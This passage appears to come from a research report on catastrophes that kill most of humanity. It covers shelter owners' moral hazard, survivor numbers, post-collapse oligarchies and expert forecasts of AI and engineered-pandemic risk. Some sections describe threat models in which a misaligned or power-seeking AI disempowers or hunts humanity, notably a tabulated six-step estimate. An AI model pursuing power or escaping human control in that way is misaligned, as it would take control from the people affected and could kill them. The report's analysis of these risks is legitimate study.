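Belief in a shelter changes its owner's choice whether or not the shelter works. Suppose an owner believes that the chance of survival is 80 percent when it is really 17 percent, and faces a project with a 30 percent risk. In units of L, the owner expects a gain of 0.07 and a loss of 0.06, so the project looks slightly worthwhile. The true expected loss is about 0.25, which far exceeds the gain. For people outside, who have no protection, the expected loss is 0.30.

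Concern for others weakens this effect. If the owner weighs their own loss equally with that of a typical person without a shelter, 80 percent confidence raises the limit only to 14 percent.

The size of the gain matters as much as the shelter. Jones points out that rich people should be less willing to gamble because more money would improve their lives less. If a billionaire's gain is worth only 2 percent of the loss, then with 80 percent confidence in a shelter they would accept a risk of up to 9 percent, the same as the unprotected person in the table. Bostrom similarly expects comfortable, secure people to prefer a later launch than people who are old, ill or poor.

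Some rich people are old, and a superintelligence might extend their lives, which money can't yet buy. Those who launch it might also gain unusual profits and fame. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) warns that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. One reason is that in an extinction they would lose only the rest of their own lives, while humanity would also lose every later generation. Such people may therefore take more risk than an impartial planner would, even without a bunker to protect them.

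### Does protection make people careless?

Economists have studied moral hazard for decades, with mixed findings. Most of this research covers losses small enough for people to see what happens and try again.

*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, 2004) compared US states between 1970 and 1998. It found that wider car insurance coverage and laws limiting drivers' liability for accidents both led to more road deaths. Drivers evidently took less care when somebody else would pay for the damage.

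Seat belts are a closer parallel to shelters, because they protect the driver from injury but don't protect pedestrians. If belts made drivers reckless, more people outside the car should have died as belt use spread. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found no significant sign of this in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). People may respond less to protection against death than to protection against financial loss, perhaps because even a protected driver badly wants to avoid a crash.

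Research on disaster insurance gives another reason for doubt. *Moral Hazard in Natural Disaster Insurance Markets* (Hudson et al., 2017) used surveys of households in Germany and the United States and found no moral hazard. This may be because cautious people both buy insurance and take other precautions. Similarly, bunker owners may have built shelters because they fear catastrophe more than other people do. That fear could also make them more likely to support safety work.

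The financial crisis of 2008 is the best-known case in which a few executives took risks that hurt millions of others. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found that bank chiefs had not sold their shares in advance and lost very large sums, which suggests that many of them misjudged the danger and did not feel protected from it. However, *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) calculated that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had already taken out about $2.4 billion between 2000 and 2008, so they could lose a fortune in shares and still be very rich.

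None of these cases involved a danger that could kill most people. They support only the conclusion that protection sometimes makes people less careful, especially when others pay for the damage.

### What AI executives have said and done

There is no good direct evidence that shelters have changed decisions about AI. Growiec and Prettner report that in interviews, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned chances of an AI catastrophe of about 10 to 25 percent, while their companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, kept building more powerful systems. Those figures are far above Growiec and Prettner's main limit but below the 29 percent that Jones's impartial planner accepts at a risk aversion of 2 if AI halves the death rate. An executive could therefore continue out of concern for others, or because they believe a less careful rival would take their place.

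Altman described supplies and an escape plan in 2016, but he told The Wall Street Journal in 2023 that none of his preparations would help if AGI went wrong. If he believes this, s is close to zero for the danger his own company might create, and his preparations should hardly affect his choices about it. Ilya Sutskever's talk of a bunker for OpenAI's researchers shows that someone close to the decision connected protection with the release of AGI. But a bunker meant to keep other people out might have made the researchers less afraid of a war over AGI without making them less afraid of AGI itself.

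Better evidence would come from comparing the decisions of similar leaders with and without shelters, or from a case in which one person accepted more risk after gaining protection. Such evidence is very hard to collect because leaders' plans and deliberations are private.

Moral hazard may be more likely in biology, where a vaccine or a sealed building can protect someone. If a dangerous experiment promises a gain worth a thousandth of the researcher's life, a researcher without protection should refuse a risk of catastrophe above about 0.1 percent. A vaccine that gives them an 80 percent chance of survival raises that limit to about 0.5 percent, which allows five times as much danger to everyone else. Mirror bacteria are different, because a researcher who understood the case against them would know that a vaccine could not save the crops.

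### A danger from which nobody is safe

Pueyo (2018) argues in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that superintelligence could give the powerful a reason to act with everyone else. Pueyo imagines that engineers have made AI obey its owners, but that companies compete with almost no political limits. The fastest-growing companies would displace the others and eventually replace their own human managers with machines, which would make better decisions. They would also have a reason to stop paying shareholders, since a company that kept all its earnings could grow faster.

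Rich people can currently shield themselves from many environmental and social problems. In Pueyo's scenario, they would lose their wealth and position along with everyone else, so reform would no longer be against their interests. Pueyo expects only a few of them to accept this at first but hopes those few could persuade others.

Under the formula, persuading a confident owner that no shelter would work could by itself lower the risk they would accept from 33 to 9 percent. They would still accept some risk because the expected gain remains. The argument also fails with owners who think they will control the AI, since they rely on that control rather than a bunker to keep them safe. In Pueyo's scenario, the danger comes from competition that no single owner can stop, so even owners who agreed with one another would need governments to change the rules.

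### Who gets to choose the risk

The planner in an economic model has no personal safety, company or shelter to consider. Growiec and Prettner expect the actual decision to fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, some of whom seem unusually willing to accept existential risk. Their preferences would then replace everyone else's. Wood's term "Oligarch Control Problem" fits this difficulty, because the public needs a way to control the very rich people who own a powerful AI as well as the AI itself.

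*Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, argues that a small, unrepresentative group has shaped the study of such dangers around its own ideals, especially the hope that advanced technology will bring a vast and wonderful future. People with that hope may see delay as a terrible loss and consider a dangerous project worthwhile. They may also recommend extreme measures, such as intrusive surveillance, to people who had no part in defining the threat. Cremer and Kemp want a more varied field and more democratic decisions about which risks to take.

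A small group of specialists often notices a danger first, as happened with mirror life, and some details, such as a method for breaking cryptography, are unsafe to publish. These are good reasons to let experts investigate and advise, but not to let them decide how much danger everyone else must accept.

A democratic vote might also favour the gamble, since Bostrom's argument might appeal strongly to voters who are old or seriously ill. A vote would at least count many people who bear the risk and have no shelter, although it would leave out children and, unless it were global, most of humanity. Specialists do not all share the same ideals either, and some of the sharpest objections to Bostrom's paper came from people who have worked on AI risk for years.

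### Spreading the protection

Governments could protect more people instead of trying to take shelters away from a few. If everyone had an 80 percent chance of surviving a catastrophe, even an impartial planner might accept a 33 percent risk of one. The expected share of humanity killed would then be about 7 percent, because a catastrophe would kill only a fifth of people. That share is 9 percent if nobody has protection and the risk is 9 percent, and about 33 percent if only the decision-maker has protection and accepts a 33 percent risk. In this example, shared protection therefore saves lives even if it leads society to take more risk, while private protection can increase deaths.

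Public stockpiles are the simplest step. For $300 million, a government could buy 10 million reusable respirators at $30 each, enough for the health, food, water and power workers of a fairly large country. Fortune reports that Mark Zuckerberg's Hawaiian ranch is worth about the same amount. Workers would need to have the respirators nearby and know how to wear them. If officials had to argue for weeks before opening a warehouse, the stockpile would mostly help people with influence over those officials.

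Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps can remove or kill airborne germs that no one has identified, so they protect people who have received no warning. If half of all infections in an outbreak happen in shared buildings and cleaner air prevents 80 percent of those, a disease that would have spread from each patient to three others spreads to 1.8 instead. The share of people who eventually catch it falls from 94 to about 73 percent. Cleaner air would slow such a disease and make other measures more effective, but it would not stop the disease on its own. It would do little against mirror bacteria in soil and would not restrain a superintelligence.

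Liability makes the people who choose a risk pay for the harm, but no company could pay for billions of deaths, and there might be no courts left to order payment. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes extra damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of something far worse. A company would then owe a large sum while it and the courts still existed. This works only if smaller accidents happen first, which is more likely with unreliable AI systems than with the first escape of a mirror organism.

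Approval by an outside board is a better safeguard for a project that could do irreversible harm without warning. Board members should have no share in the profits and no private place in a shelter. In the example, a member who stood to gain only what other citizens would gain should refuse any risk above 9 percent, however confident the project's owner felt. The board would also need to include people who would bear the danger, and to have the power to inspect the work and stop it.

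Requiring approval can also do harm. Bostrom warns that badly designed limits on AI could add paperwork without improving safety, move the work to military programmes or less careful countries, or lead to a ban that nobody can lift. These concerns apply more strongly to a permanent ban on everything than to a rule that covers only the most dangerous projects and lets them proceed when independent tests show that the risk has fallen. Under such a rule, the developer would have to persuade people who would die if the tests were wrong.

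## What would become of the survivors

Survivors would have to feed themselves, raise children and keep or rebuild some kind of civilization. In a 2020 analysis, Luisa Rodriguez used three cases to examine how likely they would be to die out within about a generation.

| Deaths at the start | Other damage | Who lives on | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (4 billion people left) | None | Tens of millions, even if industry fails everywhere | Exceedingly unlikely |
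| 90% (800 million left) | Infrastructure, and the climate for up to a decade | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% (800,000 left) | Infrastructure, and the climate for a time | Probably tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

The first row covers a case in which industrial farming, water supply, power and government all stop at once around the world. Rodriguez doubts that this would happen with 4 billion people alive and infrastructure intact, and most of the experts she interviewed agreed. But one told her that some specialists expect the economy to collapse once 40 percent of people have died or stopped working.

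### Food, tools and skills

Survivors would at first live on supplies left by the dead. Rodriguez expects people to hoard and fight over these supplies, which would then keep a smaller number alive for one to ten years. The world usually stores enough grain for three or four months of normal use. If 90 percent of people died and the stores survived, that grain would last the rest about three years. If 99 percent died, there would be enough for about thirty years, though much of it would spoil first.

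During that time, people would have to learn to farm, fish or hunt without fuel and fertiliser. Rodriguez describes well-equipped European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably. More than 100 men on the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. But between 1 and 2 billion people already live by subsistence farming. Even if half of them died and only a tenth of the rest could keep farming, at least 50 million would have the knowledge and resources to survive.

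Specialised skills would be much scarcer. If one person in 100,000 knows how to run a certain kind of chemical plant, about 80,000 people have that skill today. After a catastrophe that killed 99.99 percent of people at random, about eight would be left, perhaps on different continents. Survivors could live among intact factories that they didn't know how to run.

### How few people would be enough?

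Biologists who study endangered species often use the "50/500 rule". As The Conversation explains, a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding, and a larger one to keep enough genetic variety to adapt to new conditions. The rule puts that larger figure at 500. Effective size measures how fast a population loses genetic variety. The share lost in each generation is

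1 / (2 × effective size),

or 1 percent at 50 and 0.1 percent at 500.

Effective size is usually much smaller than the number of people. Scientific American reports an estimate that about 1.2 million years ago, humanity's ancestors numbered some 55,500 but had an effective size of 18,500. At that ratio of three to one, the rule's two minimums would be about 150 and 1,500 people. An uneven balance of the sexes lowers effective size further. With m men and f women, it is at most about 4mf / (m + f), so a submarine crew of 100 men and 10 women would have an effective size of at most about 36.

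Other estimates are similar but rest on different assumptions. Rodriguez puts the minimum at 100 to 1,000 people, if the sexes are reasonably balanced. The anthropologist Cameron Smith told Live Science that populations in the low hundreds can probably survive for many centuries, leaving aside hazards such as a nuclear winter. Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, give 300 as the number of people who could eventually repopulate the world. If that population grew by 1 percent a year, it would take about 1,700 years to reach 8 billion. At 0.1 percent, which is faster than humanity grew for most of its history, it would take about 17,000 years.

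Small populations have recovered before. Rodriguez notes that the roughly 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, though they have higher rates of several inherited diseases. Smithsonian Magazine's *Our Human Ancestors Very Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago, Genetics Suggest* describes a disputed study that estimated the ancestors of modern humans fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals. Unlike most people today, those ancestors already knew how to live without farms or factories.

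Genetics is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Rodriguez expects extinction to become more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000, well above any of these minimums. Eight thousand people in one fertile valley might do well, but if the same number were split into 80 bands of 100, each band could fail after a bad harvest or an outbreak of disease. Bands could merge, but some might avoid strangers for fear of infection.

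### When the danger remains

Having many separate groups protects humanity as long as their misfortunes are separate too. Rodriguez gives an example with 8 million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000. Even if each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is

0.99^800,

or about 1 in 3,000. With only eight groups of a million people, it is 92 percent, though Rodriguez finds it implausible that so large a group would be so likely to disappear.

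A single cause that could reach every group would undo most of this protection. Such a cause is fairly unlikely after a pandemic has ended. Mirror bacteria could be one, because they might reach every farm and forest. A superintelligence still hunting people would be worse, and the number of survivors would then depend mostly on its goals.

Even a population that is safe from extinction may never rebuild an industrial civilization. The first industrial societies burned coal from shallow seams, and people have already dug up much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. Survivors would have scrap metal, books and the knowledge that machines are possible, but nobody knows whether these advantages would make up for the lost fuel. Some AI catastrophes might leave more industry than there is now, but survivors would benefit only if they could control it.

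### A future with bunkers on the Moon

*Projections of Earth's technosphere*, by Jacob Haqq-Misra, George Profitiliotis and Ravi Kopparapu, describes possible versions of Earth 1,000 years from now, several of which include rulers, collapses and recoveries. The researchers used these futures as examples to study what signs of technology astronomers might look for on other planets.

The researchers began with two possible economies, four political systems and two kinds of society, which make 16 combinations. Five features of technology, such as where it is located and whether it can act without people, make 360 combinations. Pairing each social combination with each technological one gives 5,760 possible futures. The researchers then ruled out pairs of features that seemed to contradict each other, such as rule by one person in a society without a hierarchy. They used Anthropic's Claude model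 to draft arguments for and against each pair, then corrected its mistakes and made the decisions themselves. This left three social combinations and 11 technological ones. The researchers discarded poor matches between these and merged similar ones to get ten scenarios, then added details such as population and land use.

In the "Ouroboros" scenario, named after the snake that eats its own tail, a class of oligarchs takes power after an AI catastrophe. They have private bunkers underground and on the Moon, and they extract as much as they can from the Earth, hoping to leave ordinary human life behind before the next collapse. Specialised tools improve, but people understand less and less about how whole systems work.

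The "Sword of Damocles" scenario also has a few rulers and a strict hierarchy. Tiny machines regulate most of the living world, and masses of labourers maintain the delicate technology that keeps everyone alive.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues call all ten futures plausible but make no claim about how probable each one is. They assume from the start that humans have not gone extinct, so the absence of extinction from the list is not a finding. In Ouroboros, one of these futures, the population peaks at about 30 billion before a collapse.

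### Simulating the collapses

In April 2026, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis published a follow-up, also called *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, in which they simulated 1,000 years of each scenario 200 times. In each simulated year, a civilization adds some technology and uses up resources. It collapses if the resources run out or a random disaster strikes. After a collapse, it loses part of its technology, lies dormant for a period and starts again with a fixed share of its original resources.

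The table compares five of the scenarios. The third column comes from dividing each scenario's starting resources by the amount it uses each year.

| Scenario | Chance of a random disaster each year | Years until resources first run out | Average number of collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | 0 | Never | 0 |
| Ouroboros | 0 | 615 | About 2 |
| Sword of Damocles | 0.5% | 1,600 | About 4.5 |
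| Living with the Land | 0 | 240 | About 6.6 |
| Big Brother is Watching | 0.3% | 333 | Nearly 10 |

The researchers chose these inputs to fit the stories, and the results follow closely from them. Golden Age, a world of plenty with widely shared power, never collapses because it uses up no resources and has no random disasters. In Sword of Damocles, the yearly risk of disaster is 0.5 percent, so the first disaster takes about 200 years on average. About 50 dormant years follow each collapse, so we could expect roughly four or five collapses in 1,000 years without running the simulation. Ouroboros has no random disasters, even though its story begins with an AI catastrophe.

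The simulations are therefore not forecasts. Blanco and colleagues state that the values for governance and recovery do not come from observation. They assume that oligarchies generally recover more slowly than societies with shared power, so the results can't be evidence for that claim. The 200 runs vary most inputs by only about 5 percent, far less than the real uncertainty. The rules also require every collapse to end in a recovery, so the model cannot show when a collapse would be permanent.

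It is more useful for comparing ways to recover. In most of the scenarios that collapse, the share of resources that survives and how fast people use them matter most. The Ouroboros scenario normally recovers 35 percent of its resources and collapses twice. It collapses once if it recovers 60 percent, and three times if it recovers 15 percent. In the Sword of Damocles scenario, reducing the yearly risk of disaster helps more.

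Blanco and colleagues suggest storing seeds and practical knowledge for survivors. The seed vault in Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic, holds more than a million samples. But survivors would have to find such stores and know how to use them. A picture of a bicycle may not teach someone to ride it, and a manual for a power station would leave out much more of what its operators need to know.

### Rule by those who kept the machines

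Suppose a few thousand people survive a catastrophe in control of the only working power station, the last medicine factory and most of the weapons. They could demand work and obedience from everyone who needed electricity or medicine. Some might do so with good intentions, arguing that an election would put the last machines at risk. Such an emergency government could do much good if it trained other people and gave up power as conditions improved.

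It could also refuse to give up power. With obedient machines to farm, fight and repair other machines, it would need other people as little as the governments in *Gradual Disempowerment* would. It could keep technical knowledge to itself and watch for anyone trying to build a rival workshop. If the catastrophe had destroyed every other state, no foreign power could help rebels or show them a different way to live.

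Rulers also grow old and their heirs quarrel, which limits how long a regime lasts. Medicine that greatly extended life could remove this limit, and so could an AI that kept enforcing the rulers' orders after they died. Rule by a small group might then last as long as the machines did, and most people would remain without power even if the population recovered.

All this requires machines that remain reliable and under the rulers' control. If a misaligned superintelligence caused the catastrophe, it would probably not leave a human group in charge of anything important. If the machines needed parts from thousands of suppliers that no longer existed, the rulers' advantage would shrink every year. In Ouroboros, oligarchs who no longer understand whole systems may likewise be unable to repair them.

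### Would wealth and rank still count?

A more hopeful view is that wealth and rank would lose their force within weeks or months. Shares would be worthless without companies, and land titles would mean little without courts to enforce them. If 99 percent of people died, there would be about 100 times as much land and housing per survivor, so landlords could hardly charge rent. A minister whose officials had died would have no one to command, but a nurse or an experienced farmer would be welcome almost anywhere.

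The Black Death gives this view some support. In England, surviving workers could ask for more, and real wages roughly doubled over the following century despite laws meant to hold them down. In much of eastern Europe, however, landowners later used the law to bind peasants to their estates. A shortage of workers gives them bargaining power, but it also gives powerful people a reason to stop them from leaving.

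The old rich could lose their position without society becoming more equal. The new elite might be whoever had soldiers, seed grain or a working well. Their power would depend on whether other people could leave and survive without them. Survivors of an ordinary pandemic could often move elsewhere and farm. But if mirror bacteria had spread, being expelled from a sealed shelter might be fatal, so whoever controlled the door, whether the owner or the guards, would have enormous power over the people inside.

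### Killing 99 percent or everyone

According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Derek Parfit*, the philosopher compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone in the last chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater.

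With today's population, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people. The second would kill only 80 million more, but it would also prevent all later generations from being born. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, 10^16 people could still be born, more than a million for every person now alive. Someone who believes it is good for happy people to come into existence will consider this loss far larger than the loss from the first war.

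That conclusion also requires the survivors of the first war to recover. Let V be the number of future lives at stake, in billions, and q the chance that the survivors regain that future. Moving from peace to the first war costs 7.92 + (1 − q)V, and moving from the first war to the second costs 0.08 + qV. The second loss is greater only if

q > 0.5 + 3.92 / V.

If V is enormous, the chance of recovery need only be just over one half. If a person gives future lives so little weight that V is only 10, it must be above 89 percent. If V is below about 7.8, the deaths in the first war count for more whatever the chance of recovery. When recovery from a technological dystopia is very unlikely, even someone who shares Parfit's values should consider the catastrophe that leaves 1 percent alive a greater loss than the death of that last 1 percent, because the catastrophe has already destroyed most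 of the future they could expect.

Others would give more weight to the deaths, whatever the chance of recovery. Each of the 7.9 billion has plans, relationships and a claim not to be killed, none of which a person who is never conceived has. On this view, 10^16 possible lives do not outweigh the claims of living people. Adams (1989) strongly disagrees with Parfit's case for a more impersonal morality in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*. But someone can reject that case and still care about humanity's future, for instance out of loyalty to a project that many generations have shared.

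Parfit later described an extinction in which no one is killed. *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* opens with people who discover a way to live for a thousand years that would leave them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. Anyone who thinks this would be a terrible outcome must believe that extinction is bad for some reason besides the deaths it usually involves.

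*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's guess about public opinion, using a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people instead of 99. The table covers only those who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. It shows how many of them saw a greater difference between 80 and 100 percent dying than between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying.

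| Version of the question | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about most people, but many answered differently when the question drew their attention away from the victims or towards the future. The US result for infertility could be due to chance. The last version also removes the doubt about recovery by specifying a wonderful future, so it doesn't show what people would think of survivors facing lasting ruin.

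Many people evidently care about both losses. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) reports surveys in the United States and China in which about two-thirds of participants or slightly more considered extinction within a century bad. Their strongest reasons were the loss of human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die.

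The disagreement affects how governments should spend money. On Parfit's view, a refuge like Jebari's would be an excellent purchase if it had a good chance of preventing extinction and the people inside could rebuild. Someone who gives most weight to the deaths should prefer to spend the same money on tens of millions of respirators.

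## How likely these outcomes are

Whether a government should buy refuges or respirators depends partly on how likely it is to need them. Researchers have usually asked about smaller catastrophes or about extinction. A technological dystopia, in which a technology kills most people and the survivors struggle to rebuild, lies between the two, and none of the surveys below covered it.

### Recent estimates for AI

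The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It covered AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. One question concerned a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities.

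| By | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert estimated a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe of this size, from any cause, by 2100 if progress is rapid.

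An overall figure also requires a probability for each scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier announcement about the same panel, gives averages of 28 percent for slow progress and 23 percent for rapid progress, which leaves 49 percent for something in between. If the risk in that middle case is 2 to 10 percent, the overall risk by 2100 is about 4 to 8 percent. This calculation is rough, and one reader objected that the announcement had misreported the answers about progress.

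Ten percent of humanity is about 800 million people, but a technological dystopia requires more than 4 billion deaths. The experts' figures therefore cover many disasters too small to qualify, as well as extinction.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. According to MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms would each count as catastrophic. For 18 of the risks, the experts saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. If those 18 risks were independent, at least one catastrophe would be about 85 percent likely. These estimates don't measure the chance of losing most of humanity, which would mean more than 4 billion deaths,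 over 4,000 times the study's threshold.

Some people who work on AI safety give much higher estimates for extinction itself. In September 2026, after a colleague resigned over similar concerns, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Hubinger meant within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these estimates would make little sense because they don't share a time frame or the same conditions.

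*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That shows unease, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is, because someone might want to slow down over a 2 percent risk or a 50 percent one.

### Recent estimates for biology

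Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, so by the experts' own reasoning the 1.5 percent estimate was the relevant one.

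If the annual risk is 0.3 percent, the chance of at least one such epidemic between 2027 and 2100 is about 20 percent, rising to about 67 percent if the annual risk is 1.5 percent. But 4 billion deaths would be 40,000 times the study's threshold.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that certain AI abilities could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the deaths by the added probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, or fewer than one person in 5,000 worldwide.

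### Earlier estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 6. He gave misaligned AI a 1 in 10 chance of causing one and engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance. These estimates are one person's judgements, and they exclude disasters that cause mass death but from which humanity recovers.

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Of these, 1,321 answered one version of a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. The question combines extinction with disempowerment, which need not kill anyone, so the answers are weak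 evidence of how many people the researchers expected to die.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is more useful here because it separated catastrophe from extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October 2022 and involved 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Catastrophe again meant that more than 10 percent of people died within five years, while extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The overall totals below are from Longterm Wiki's summary.

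| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.4% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered germ | 3% | 0.8% |
| Extinction from an engineered germ | 1% | 0.01% |

Subtracting each group's median probability of extinction from its median probability of catastrophe leaves about 14 percentage points for the experts and 8 for the superforecasters. Because medians do not subtract exactly, these differences are only a rough upper limit on the probability each group could have given to technological dystopia. Their actual estimates would be much lower, since the differences also include nuclear war, death tolls between 10 and 50 percent, and catastrophes from which people recover easily.

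Both groups considered biology less dangerous than AI or nuclear weapons, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The organisers feared that discussing engineered germs might spread dangerous ideas, so they asked about these germs only in surveys outside the main tournament.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the path to a catastrophe before 2070 into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

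| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI that can plan and understand strategy becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
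| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. None of the steps requires anyone to die, so even this detailed estimate does not give the chance of mass death.

### Why the numbers differ so much

No technology has ever killed most of humanity, so forecasters have no past frequency to start from. Survival so far rules out only very high risks. If the yearly chance of such a disaster had been 1 percent for the past 80 years, humanity would still have had a 45 percent chance of avoiding it.

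Definitions account for some of the disagreement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates of "doom" from below 0.01 percent, by Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that people use the word for different outcomes. It lists Paul Christiano at 46 percent, which in his 2023 post *My views on "doom"* was the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in that period at 20 percent. That is one of the few published estimates for an outcome close to the one this report covers, although it includes extinction.

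Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Attendees were probably more worried than most people, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023.

Wording may also affect the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises AI Impacts for how it framed its question. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* covers more than 4,000 researchers who were simply asked what worried them most about AI, and existential risk was not prominent in their answers. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can believe that extinction has a 5 percent chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

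Much of the remaining disagreement is about what AI will be able to do and how people will respond. In the 2026 survey, the median expert's estimate for 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

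### Forecasters after debate

Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, even though the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute then tried again with 22 people, divided into a concerned group, all of them experts, and a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much towards the other. They also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that might resolve their disagreement, but one of the best would narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about 1 point.

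The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed partly about timing. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 percent.

Even people who interpret new evidence in the same way can end up further apart. Suppose both groups see a result that is four times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it will not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies each group's odds by four, so the concerned group goes from 20 to 50 percent and the sceptics from 0.12 to about 0.5 percent. Bringing the sceptics up to 20 percent would take a result about 200 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it will not.

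Track records have not settled the dispute either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups predicted at least one important AI milestone too late. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but the experts had expected this in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035. Accurate predictions over three years are also limited evidence of skill at predicting the next 75.

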